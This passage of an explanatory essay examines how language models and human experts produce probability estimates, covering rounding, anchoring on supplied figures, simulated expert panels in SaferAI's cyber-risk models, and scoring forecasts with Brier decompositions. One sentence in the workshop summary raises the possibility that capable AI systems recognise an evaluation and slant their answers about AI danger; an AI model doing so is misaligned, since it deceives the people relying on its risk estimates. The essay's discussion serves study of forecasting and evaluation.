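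The confidence values the models gave most often were also too high. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, but only 85% of those answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct.

Dai and Wang then switched to a scale from 3 to 38, where about a fifth of the values are multiples of five. The models still chose multiples of five 58% to 68% of the time. Some also gave numbers outside the scale, up to 21% of the time in one small model. The usual endpoints therefore don't fully explain the preference. It probably comes from how often round numbers appear in training data, though the study didn't test this directly.

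A table full of multiples of five is poor evidence that a template influenced a model, since the model would probably have written them anyway. But this habit of rounding does not explain why so many ranges on the Longterm Wiki have the same width, because a model can choose round endpoints for both narrow and wide ranges.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to forecasts. Dai and Wang measured confidence in answers that were mostly right, so most of the numbers were near the top of the scale. Catastrophe forecasts are often near the bottom, where rounding to a multiple of 5% distorts them more, since a risk of 1% can become only 0% or 5%. Newer models can avoid such rounding at least sometimes. Jhang told GPT-6.1 Sol that decimals were allowed and asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates were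 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. Every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on this scale than on the usual one. The gain was small for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means that confidence reflects all the available information. Each step on the scale is worth five percentage points, so it loses little precision if the model would have used multiples of five anyway. The scale would be a bad choice for rare catastrophes, because its smallest value above zero is 5%.

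### Example values and earlier answers

The forecasting prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) includes an answer form that lists the possible outcomes and leaves a blank placeholder for each probability. The prompt in *AlphaBet* shows specific numbers, such as 0.63 for yes and 0.37 for no, and labels them as illustrative. Neither paper tests whether its design prevents copying.

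Jhang comes closer by counting how often models answered a probability problem with one of the percentages in the problem. Shorter response scales produced far fewer matches but less accurate answers. Jhang notes that the fall in matches may only mean that the shorter scales made the original numbers harder to write. Unlike the examples in a template, the percentages were also needed to solve the problem.

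A long assessment creates another possible anchor, since the model can see the numbers it has already written. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the stated confidence of three models as they answered questions over five turns of a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about three percentage points overall, contrary to the hypothesis that confidence would grow as the models built on their own answers. The drop was mostly on open-ended questions, where confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The samples were small, and even if a model's confidence in its answers stays steady, the first probability it writes in a table could still affect the next.

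### Which remedies worked

Most attempts to reduce anchoring by changing the prompt have had little effect or made it worse. Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 37% | 43% |
| Supply background knowledge | 51% | 40% |
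| Ask the model to improve its first answer | 38% | 48% |
| Train the model further on unanchored answers | 33% | 37% |
| Have the model set its own standard for judging, then answer | 25% | 41% |

The last remedy worked best for Llama. In Qwen, it reduced anchoring from 43% to 35% on the questions with a comparison, but increased it from 35% to 50% on those with an irrelevant number. Further training helped both models slightly, but most people who write assessments cannot do it.

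In November 2026, Jhang asked models for five estimates with a weight for each and took the weighted average, because averaging several guesses by the same person can improve on a single guess. This cut the anchoring index from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. The method may help a model that otherwise repeats the anchor and harm one that mostly ignores it. Both results are descriptive and fall outside the preregistered tests, so they are only suggestive.

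Of the 45 preregistered tests, which also covered other biases, 11 confirmed a difference in a particular direction, some of them for the worse. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang set in advance as meaningful. After being told that an event had happened, models estimated its probability, which should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

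In a follow-up with other model configurations, asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 points. Using or ignoring the weights in the same response changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The request had therefore changed the estimates themselves, and a better way of averaging them would not have fixed the problem.

Warnings have not helped much either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions about real events, using four models from 2024. It scored the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the four models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

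| Addition to the basic prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think of similar cases as frequencies out of 100 | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Warning about anchoring | +0.001 |
| Worked examples | +0.007 |
| Warning about round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Of these six prompts, only the Bayesian one had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, and it made forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis, the two prompts about frequencies and base rates did significantly better than the basic one. The anchoring warning mainly made forecasts less extreme: their average distance from 50% fell from 13.4 to 11.9 percentage points. This shift would be undesirable for rare catastrophes, where the right answer may be far below 50%.

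The study is a weak test of whether the warnings reduce bias. The researchers did not add an anchor to the questions, so the warnings may have had little to correct. The worked examples could also have pulled forecasts towards the values they contained without changing the average score much, if some forecasts became more accurate and others less.

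## Language models standing in for experts in AI risk models

Some AI risk modellers now use language models in place of human experts and deliberately include a starting number in the prompts. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine such models of cyberattacks in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the estimates, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Some estimates came from people and the rest from simulated experts, meaning a language model prompted to answer as a particular kind of specialist.

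### Nine scenarios and their steps

SaferAI combined existing lists of attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possible scenarios. The team removed unrealistic and near-identical combinations, favoured attacks that were already common, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help the attacker. The nine that remained range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

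The number of scenarios matters less here than in a table that adds up to 100%. Each scenario has its own expected damage in dollars per year, so adding a tenth would not require lowering the other nine estimates. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk, but the selection rule makes this less informative, since the team picked the scenarios partly because it expected that result.

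Each model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of its steps. SaferAI took the steps for each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data. An aim counts as a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. As with Carlsmith's premises, each step's probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the previous step.

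If an attacker can try two independent methods for the same step, with probabilities of success A and B, the chance that at least one works is A + B − AB. The model can therefore include alternative routes, but the team set the allowance for unlisted routes to zero for simplicity.

### The baseline and other supplied numbers

SaferAI first gave every factor a *baseline*, its value when attackers get no useful help from AI. These values came from crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and one specialist reviewed each scenario. The proposed values could already have anchored the reviewers, who saw each number and the argument for it before forming a view. SaferAI tested this with one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and a slightly wrong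 number is harder to spot than a very wrong one.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For every task, the expert imagined an AI system that could reliably solve that task and all easier ones but would usually fail harder ones, then estimated the factor's value if attackers had that system. The five answers form a curve relating benchmark performance to risk, so an analyst can look up the risk from a new AI model without going back to the experts.

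In SaferAI's earlier pilot study, experts saw a baseline probability before they answered, and some of their estimates stayed close to it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating malware successfully, a figure from professional forecasters. Seven of the twenty people invited answered every question. The experts estimated the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

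The experts had good reason to start from 25%, since the question was how far AI would raise it, so staying close to that baseline is not necessarily an error. But if they adjusted too little, the error grows when the model multiplies several steps. Suppose AI actually raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 70%. The attack's overall chance of success then rises from 3% to 17%. If anchoring removes a third of the increase at each step, the experts estimate 63% per step, and the overall chance comes to only 10%.

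The simulated experts' prompts also included the time the fastest human team had needed for a Cybench task, which could anchor their view of its difficulty. To save effort, SaferAI did not ask for new estimates of probabilities with a baseline of at least 85% and used the baseline instead.

### Nine people and five profiles

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each expert estimated ten factors in a single scenario, ransomware against small firms, at five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates needed a best guess, a range, a confidence level and a written reason. The experts then held a group discussion and made all the estimates again. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI made attackers worse. The baseline did not anchor that expert, probably because the expert overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for one factor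 at all five levels of AI ability.

The simulated panel covered all nine scenarios, which required thousands of estimates. It was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five different profiles. One was a "red team operator", who attacks clients' systems to test them and cares about what works in practice. The model received its profile and the baseline, analysed the benchmark task, and described what else an AI system able to solve it could do. It then set a lowest and a highest plausible value, checked its first answer for over- and underconfidence, and considered whether the implications were realistic before giving a final number. One human specialist checked all the values for implausible ones, again with the numbers already in view.

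To combine the estimates, the team turned each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution, had a computer draw values from the distributions many times, and multiplied them. Each draw took all its factors from the same expert, which avoids the problem in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* of mixing steps from people with incompatible views. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the average of the distribution is

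average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the best guess and a and b are limits fitted to the expert's range. Since the best guess has four times the weight of either limit, one that sticks to the baseline will usually keep the average near it too.

Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario, so Murray and colleagues could compare them. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half as high, the expected damage is an eighth as high. In some cases, the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated panel's.

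The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks. Both panels started from the same baselines, and no probability can exceed 100%, so they would agree closely if both adjusted too little, whatever the true probabilities were. The quantities also had baselines but no upper limit, and the panels disagreed on them.

### What the four validation tests could detect

Before using simulated experts on this scale, SaferAI ran four tests, which Murray and colleagues summarise in the methodology paper.

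| Test | Result | Would it reveal risk estimates that were all too high? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict solve times for Cybench tasks from their descriptions | Predictions reflected differences in difficulty | No, it checks solve times only |
| Let the imagined AI system solve harder tasks | Estimated risk rose | No |
| Change the attacker's skill or the target's defences | Estimates changed coherently | No |
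| Compare with two groups of human experts | Trends and reasons closely matched one group | Only if that group was right |

The tests mostly show that the estimates move in the right direction. Even this did not always hold in the full ransomware model, where the simulated experts sometimes gave a lower value for a harder task. This makes little sense, because a system that could solve the harder task was assumed to solve all the easier ones too. The human panel's total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, but the panelists saw all five tasks together, which may have prompted them to give rising numbers.

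SaferAI also compared estimates based on Cybench with estimates based on BountyBench for the same AI models. The two sets of estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, which the team took as a sign of internal consistency. A shared baseline could produce some of that agreement. A test for anchoring would have to change the baseline and keep everything else the same, and none of these tests did that.

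### Scalable Delphi

A second project tested simulated panels against more outside data. In *Scalable Delphi*, released in February and later extended, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had five profiles of one model independently give estimates and reasons. Another instance of the model, acting as mediator, summarised the answers without naming the profiles, which then revised their estimates. The final figure was the average. The process takes minutes, while a human Delphi study usually takes months.

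Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on known quantities, the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one rate, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to predict the missing one. Predictions from panels built from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the true rates, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On Cybench, the correlation fell to about zero or below when the prompt left out the names and descriptions, so the panels were using that information.

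The predicted rates were also close to the true rates in absolute terms. But the panels could see the other agents' scores, so they knew roughly what rates to expect. Someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented attack has no comparable results to work from.

Lorenz and Fritz then used language models to repeat three studies of human experts. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from those of the same human group by 12.8 points. Both human groups and both models gave estimates of 27–34% for the easiest task, just above the 25% baseline, and 38–82% for the hardest. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a shared and sensible view that AI systems able to solve only easy tasks give attackers little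 help.

The largest gap was on a task called Unbreakable, where the models estimated 51–61% and the people 30–39%. Human experts had pointed out that the task's recorded solve time made it look harder than it was. The models may have relied on that time without correcting for this.

In SaferAI's ransomware study, a supplied number misled the models. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. Each panel should have started from $550,000, but four of its five profiles multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that figure.

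The third study compared model and human estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the models' medians were about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120 millimetres. The gap remained even though the human results were published in 2019 and could have been in the models' training data. It is not yet known which estimates are more accurate. Across all three studies, model estimates were close to human estimates on questions near known baselines and diverged on questions further from them. Estimates of AI catastrophe are very far from any known baseline.

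### How correlation can hide a wrong level

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It does not change if someone adds the same amount to every estimate or multiplies every estimate by the same positive number. If

estimate = a + b × true value

with b above zero, the correlation is exactly 1 for any a and b. The mixture formula for the pull towards equal shares has this form. With a pull of 0.4 on yes-or-no questions, true probabilities of 1%, 5% and 20% become 20.6%, 23% and 32%. The correlation is perfect, though the smallest risk looks about twenty times too large. A template that distorted every estimate by the same rule would pass a test based on correlation alone.

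Predictions can also be right on average but correlate poorly with the true values. As a simple comparison, Lorenz and Fritz predicted each agent's success rate on two of the benchmarks by averaging the rates of all the other agents. These predictions have exactly the right average, but their correlation with the true rates is −1, because removing a high scorer lowers the average of the rest. A validation study therefore needs to report the size and direction of the errors along with the correlation. Validating risk estimates usually means comparing them with human judgements, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between two methods does not rule out that both are wrong.

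### Why five profiles are not five judges

Averaging several people's estimates helps because some of their errors cancel out. Errors that they share remain. If n judges are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Suppose ρ is 0.8 for five profiles of the same model. They are then worth about 1.2 independent judges. Fifty profiles, the number in an earlier study that SaferAI drew on, would be worth hardly any more, and no number of profiles could be worth more than 1.25.

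The true value of ρ is unknown, but Lorenz and Fritz provide evidence that profiles add little variety. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between profiles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same profile. After the mediator's summary, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the panel's estimates by two or three points.

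A narrow spread among profiles is poor evidence that an estimate is precise. The profiles have the same training and, in SaferAI's case, are given the same baseline, so they can easily make the same mistake. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between different models. Human experts also influence one another, and in the ransomware study their estimates moved closer together after discussion, but they start with different educations and careers.

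### The case for and against simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Murray co-authored, reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods. The main argument for simulated experts was that few people understand both AI and a field such as malware, their time is expensive, and a detailed risk model needs more estimates than they can provide. Participants also found the correlations between simulated and human answers promising.

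However, nobody has shown that the models' estimates are accurate in absolute terms, and human experts disagree so much that they are an uncertain standard for checking them. A model's answers depend on its training data, which cover some subjects much better than others. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, especially if more capable ones can recognise an evaluation and slant their answers. Even a good estimate might not persuade policymakers, who are used to trusting human experts.

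Unproven accuracy is the most serious of these problems, because anyone who could check the answers could also detect bias from training or deliberate distortion. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated experts with human oversight. They also prioritise comparing different models over comparing prompts, which makes sense because the profiles changed the estimates little.

### Changing an input and running it again

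SaferAI's models contain defaults that a user could easily miss. For example, they treat all parameters as independent, as one of the modellers explains in a comment under the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. If attacks that succeed more often also attract more attackers, multiplying the separate averages gives too low a total. Modelling links between parameters would require more guesses, since ten parameters form 45 pairs.

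But a critic can find and change this assumption, and the baselines too. Someone who doubts the 25% baseline in the malware study could give a simulated panel 40%, or no baseline, and see within minutes how far the answers move. Changing one step also changes the total, because the model calculates the total from the steps. On the Longterm Wiki's pause page, by contrast, a reader could correct every step without affecting the headline estimate, and nobody can survey its unnamed experts again with a different form.

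The nuclear industry went through a similar change. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that a 1975 study of reactor accidents drew intense criticism and that the US regulator partly rejected its findings four years later. The study was still useful because its assumptions were explicit, so critics could dispute particular data and modelling choices. Murray and colleagues likewise publish their figures for others to criticise, and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

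This approach is easier for cybercrime than for the risks in most scenario tables. Criminals attacked companies before they had AI, so analysts can use past records to set a baseline. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control over AI systems has no baseline without AI.

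## Scored forecasts: how much information probabilities carry

Once events have settled a set of forecasts, anyone can check them without a baseline or a second panel of experts. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = sum of (forecast − outcome)² / number of forecasts

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster can score well by knowing how often events of some kind happen, without knowing which of them will happen. Meteorologists separate these two kinds of knowledge by splitting the score into three parts:

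Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, put all the forecasts that gave the same probability into one group. If f is a group's forecast, r is the share of its events that happened, and b is the share of all events that happened, then

reliability = average of (f − r)²

resolution = average of (r − b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

where the averages are over all the forecasts. Reliability measures errors in calibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. A high resolution is good. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and no forecaster can change it.

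### Perfect calibration without information

Suppose two analysts forecast the same ten events, two of which happen. Analyst A gives every event 20%. Analyst B gives 60% to three events, including the two that happen, and 3% to the other seven.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.002 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.093 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
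| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.45 bits |

B's resolution is (3 × (0.667 − 0.2)² + 7 × (0 − 0.2)²) / 10, or 0.093. A is perfectly calibrated and B is slightly off, since two out of three is more than 60%. But someone with the money to prepare for only three of the ten events would learn nothing from A about which to choose. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the overall frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast, though few people would call it informative.

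*Mutual information* measures how much a forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It uses entropy, which for an event of probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a 20% chance has 0.72 bits. A reader starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each event, and A's forecasts don't change that. B rated three events likelier than the rest, and two of them happened, so the entropy for those three is 0.92 bits each. It is zero for the other seven, which makes the average 0.28 bits. B's forecasts therefore remove 0.45 of the original 0.72 bits.

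Mutual information does not depend on which numbers B attached to the two groups. If B had written 25% and 15% instead of 60% and 3%, the Brier score would have risen to 0.135, but the resolution and the mutual information would have been the same. With enough past outcomes, a reader could discover that B's "25%" events happen two times in three and correct the figure. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that such a correction can improve only the reliability part of the score. In the paper's example, an event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but no later adjustment of the 50% can recover the difference between the two kinds of case.

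Some of the distortion a template can cause is therefore correctable. If the template pulls the probabilities in a list towards equal shares with constant strength, as in the mixture formula, they move closer together but keep their order, so a reader with a record of outcomes could undo the pull. If the template makes the author write the same number for different risks, the difference between them can't be recovered. There is no record of outcomes for AI catastrophes, so even the correctable distortion remains.

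Varied probabilities don't prove that forecasts are informative either. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, distinguishes resolution from *sharpness*, the tendency to forecast extreme values, which depends on the forecasts alone. An analyst who gave 60% to three of the ten events, picked at random, would be as sharp as B. There is about a 1 in 15 chance that those three would include both events that happened, so ten events are far too few to establish that B has any skill.

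A forecaster can score well by repeating a number it was given. *The copier line*, an analysis of how AI systems score on prediction-market questions, mentions a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. If the prices were accurate, so were the forecasts, but a reader who already had the prices would gain almost nothing from the model. Similarly, an author who copies a sound base rate from a template can score well while adding almost no information for a reader who has the template.

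### What rounding destroys, and for whom

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much information real forecasts would lose on a coarser scale. The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics with 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and scored the results again. Seven bins correspond to the verbal scale used in some US intelligence reports, which runs from "remote" to "almost certain". Three bins correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and two bins correspond to saying only whether something is likely.

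| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Median increase with 7 bins | With 3 bins | With 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters most, because their forecasts carried the most information. The average increases in superforecasters' scores were even larger, at 40%, 236% and 562%, but these percentages exaggerate the harm. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and rounding it to 7% raises the score about fiftyfold, but only to 0.005.

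An average superforecaster could make use of about 11 bins, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Multiples of five give 21 values, so rounding to them should lose most people little information on ordinary political questions. About three quarters of forecasts in the tournament were multiples of five, so round numbers in a scenario table are weak evidence that its author knew nothing. Friedman and colleagues also found that, after accounting for accuracy, teamwork and an hour of probability training predicted how many bins a person could use, while education, numeracy and thinking style did not.

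The value of precision at low probabilities depends on the forecaster's skill. When superforecasters gave an event less than a one-in-seven chance, rounding to seven bins made their median score 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, rounding improved the median score by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Many people who wrote 1% or 2% had evidently been too confident. These figures support Friedman's statement to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but only for the best forecasters. A skilled author therefore needs a form that allows 0.1%, though an unskilled author could use that option to give an overconfident estimate.

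The study is a limited guide to AI risk because the average forecast came only 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues also did not vary the form. They rounded numbers that people had already chosen freely, so their results leave out any effect a coarse form has on the judgement behind the number. *Precision of sets of forecasts* discusses testing finer precision by adding a little random noise to forecasts in log odds and scoring them again. If the score does not get worse, the last digits carried no information.

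Readers may also fail to take in the information in an assessment. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* found that, on average, reading analysts' reports did not make readers' own probabilities more accurate.

### The record of AI forecasts

The 2022 existential risk tournament included questions on AI progress that have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes.

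| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because faster progress in language models raised them all. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

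The experts' advantage on AI did not give them a better score overall. On climate technology, they were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the true figure was $7.50. The experts expected faster change in both fields but were right only about AI, so their better AI forecasts could partly reflect general optimism about technology.

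Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. A form filled with "no change" would have scored well on such questions, for the same reason Analyst A did, but it would have missed the leap in AI. Taking the median of all participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

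In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of results. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own, and those predicted faster progress than most.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
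| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

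According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted for six months ahead tended to arrive within six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Of the five results Todd formally forecast, three fell within the stated range and two were far above it. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the five about a quarter of the time, even with independent questions. Again, the misses have a common cause. Todd says the forecasts often fell between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and the faster one continued.

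Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the median was 20 points too low. A one-year difference in the deadline thus separated a 0.7-point miss on FrontierMath from Todd's 62-point miss, although the two forecasts also came from different people.

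Todd gives another reason for the misses, which applies directly to ranges of standard width. On the curve that AI progress has followed, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and thinks in percentage points will expect a score of 10% to rise to only 12%.

Fixed probabilities can still carry information if the forecaster chooses the events. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names two tasks in each of five fields: an easier one that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Because the probabilities were set in advance, the forecaster used their knowledge only to choose the tasks. If four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones happened, the Brier score would be 0.16, the same as Analyst A's. But half of these ten events would have happened, so the uncertainty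 would be 0.25, the resolution 0.09 and the mutual information 0.28 bits. Raw scores are therefore a poor way to compare forecasters who answered different sets of questions.

### Checking a standard range against its record

Scored forecasts can also show whether a customary range is wide enough. The US Energy Information Administration publishes an annual reference case for quantities such as gas prices and electricity sales, with alternative scenarios around it. It attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, though readers often treat the highest and lowest as the limits of what is likely. Some outcomes have differed from the reference case by several hundred per cent.

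Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested the scenarios on 18 quantities. They collected the errors of the outlooks from 1985 to 2002 and grouped them by how many years ahead each forecast was. For each later outlook, they centred a bell curve on the reference case and gave it the spread of past errors for the same number of years ahead. They then scored the curves and the published scenarios against what happened up to 2015. Their measure extends the Brier score to quantities and favours narrow ranges, provided they are right. For every possible value, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be below that value, subtracts 1 if it was or 0 if it wasn't, and squares the difference, then adds up the squares.

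The curves based on past errors did significantly better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities. For gas prices and electricity sales, the scenarios hardly improved on the reference case alone. An author could have obtained a better range by ignoring the scenarios and using the errors in earlier outlooks. Forecasters also use past errors to draw the cone around a hurricane's expected track.

This method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Thirty years of outlooks is a small sample, markets and rules change, and a bell curve may understate extreme errors. Correcting for the direction of past errors made most forecasts worse, so the record was a better guide to the width of the range than to its centre. Scoring scenarios as probabilities is also somewhat unfair when their publisher offers none, but the test shows whether readers should use them that way.

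The high and low variants of the United Nations' population projections added or subtracted half a child per woman in every country and every future period, as *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) describes. Half a child is 10% of a fertility rate of five and nearly 40% of a rate of 1.3. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) notes that the variants had no probabilistic meaning. For Egypt's fertility rate, they happened to lie close to the limits of an 80% interval from a statistical model, but nobody could have known that from the variants. The modellers tested their method by fitting it to data from 1950 to 1990 and projecting the next 20 years for 159 countries, and its intervals were reasonably well calibrated. The UN released its first official probabilistic projections for all countries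 in July 2014, according to *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2015).

AI risk assessors could do the same for the measurable parts of their scenarios. They now have a few years of errors from forecasts of test scores and revenue, and could use them to set a better width for their ranges than ten points either side.

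### Tests that need no outcome

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their views on long-run risks, so a good short-run record does not show whose estimates of catastrophe to believe. Assessors can instead test the estimates themselves by checking whether they are coherent, whether they change when the evidence changes, whether they stay the same when the form changes, and whether independent estimators agree.

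The table shows how four bad ways of estimating would fare.

| Way of estimating | Coherent | Changes with evidence | Stable across forms | Agrees with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every separate risk 20% | Yes | No | Yes | Only if others do the same |
| Split 100% equally among the listed outcomes | Within each list | No | No | If everyone has the same list |
| Copy a supplied figure | If the supplied figures are | Only if the figure does | If the figure stays | If everyone sees the figure |
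| Follow the evidence but give ten times the right odds | Can be | Yes | Yes | If others make the same error |

Coherence is the easiest to test. An assessor can check that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%, that a later deadline never lowers a probability, and that a headline estimate matches the steps it is supposed to rest on. The Longterm Wiki's estimate for a pause fails the last check. Incoherence worsens a forecast's score whatever the outcome. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 35% for a blockade of Taiwan and 88% for no blockade, which add up to 123%. Taking 11.5 points off each gives 23.5% and 76.5%, which improves the pair's average Brier score by 0.013 whether or not the blockade happens.

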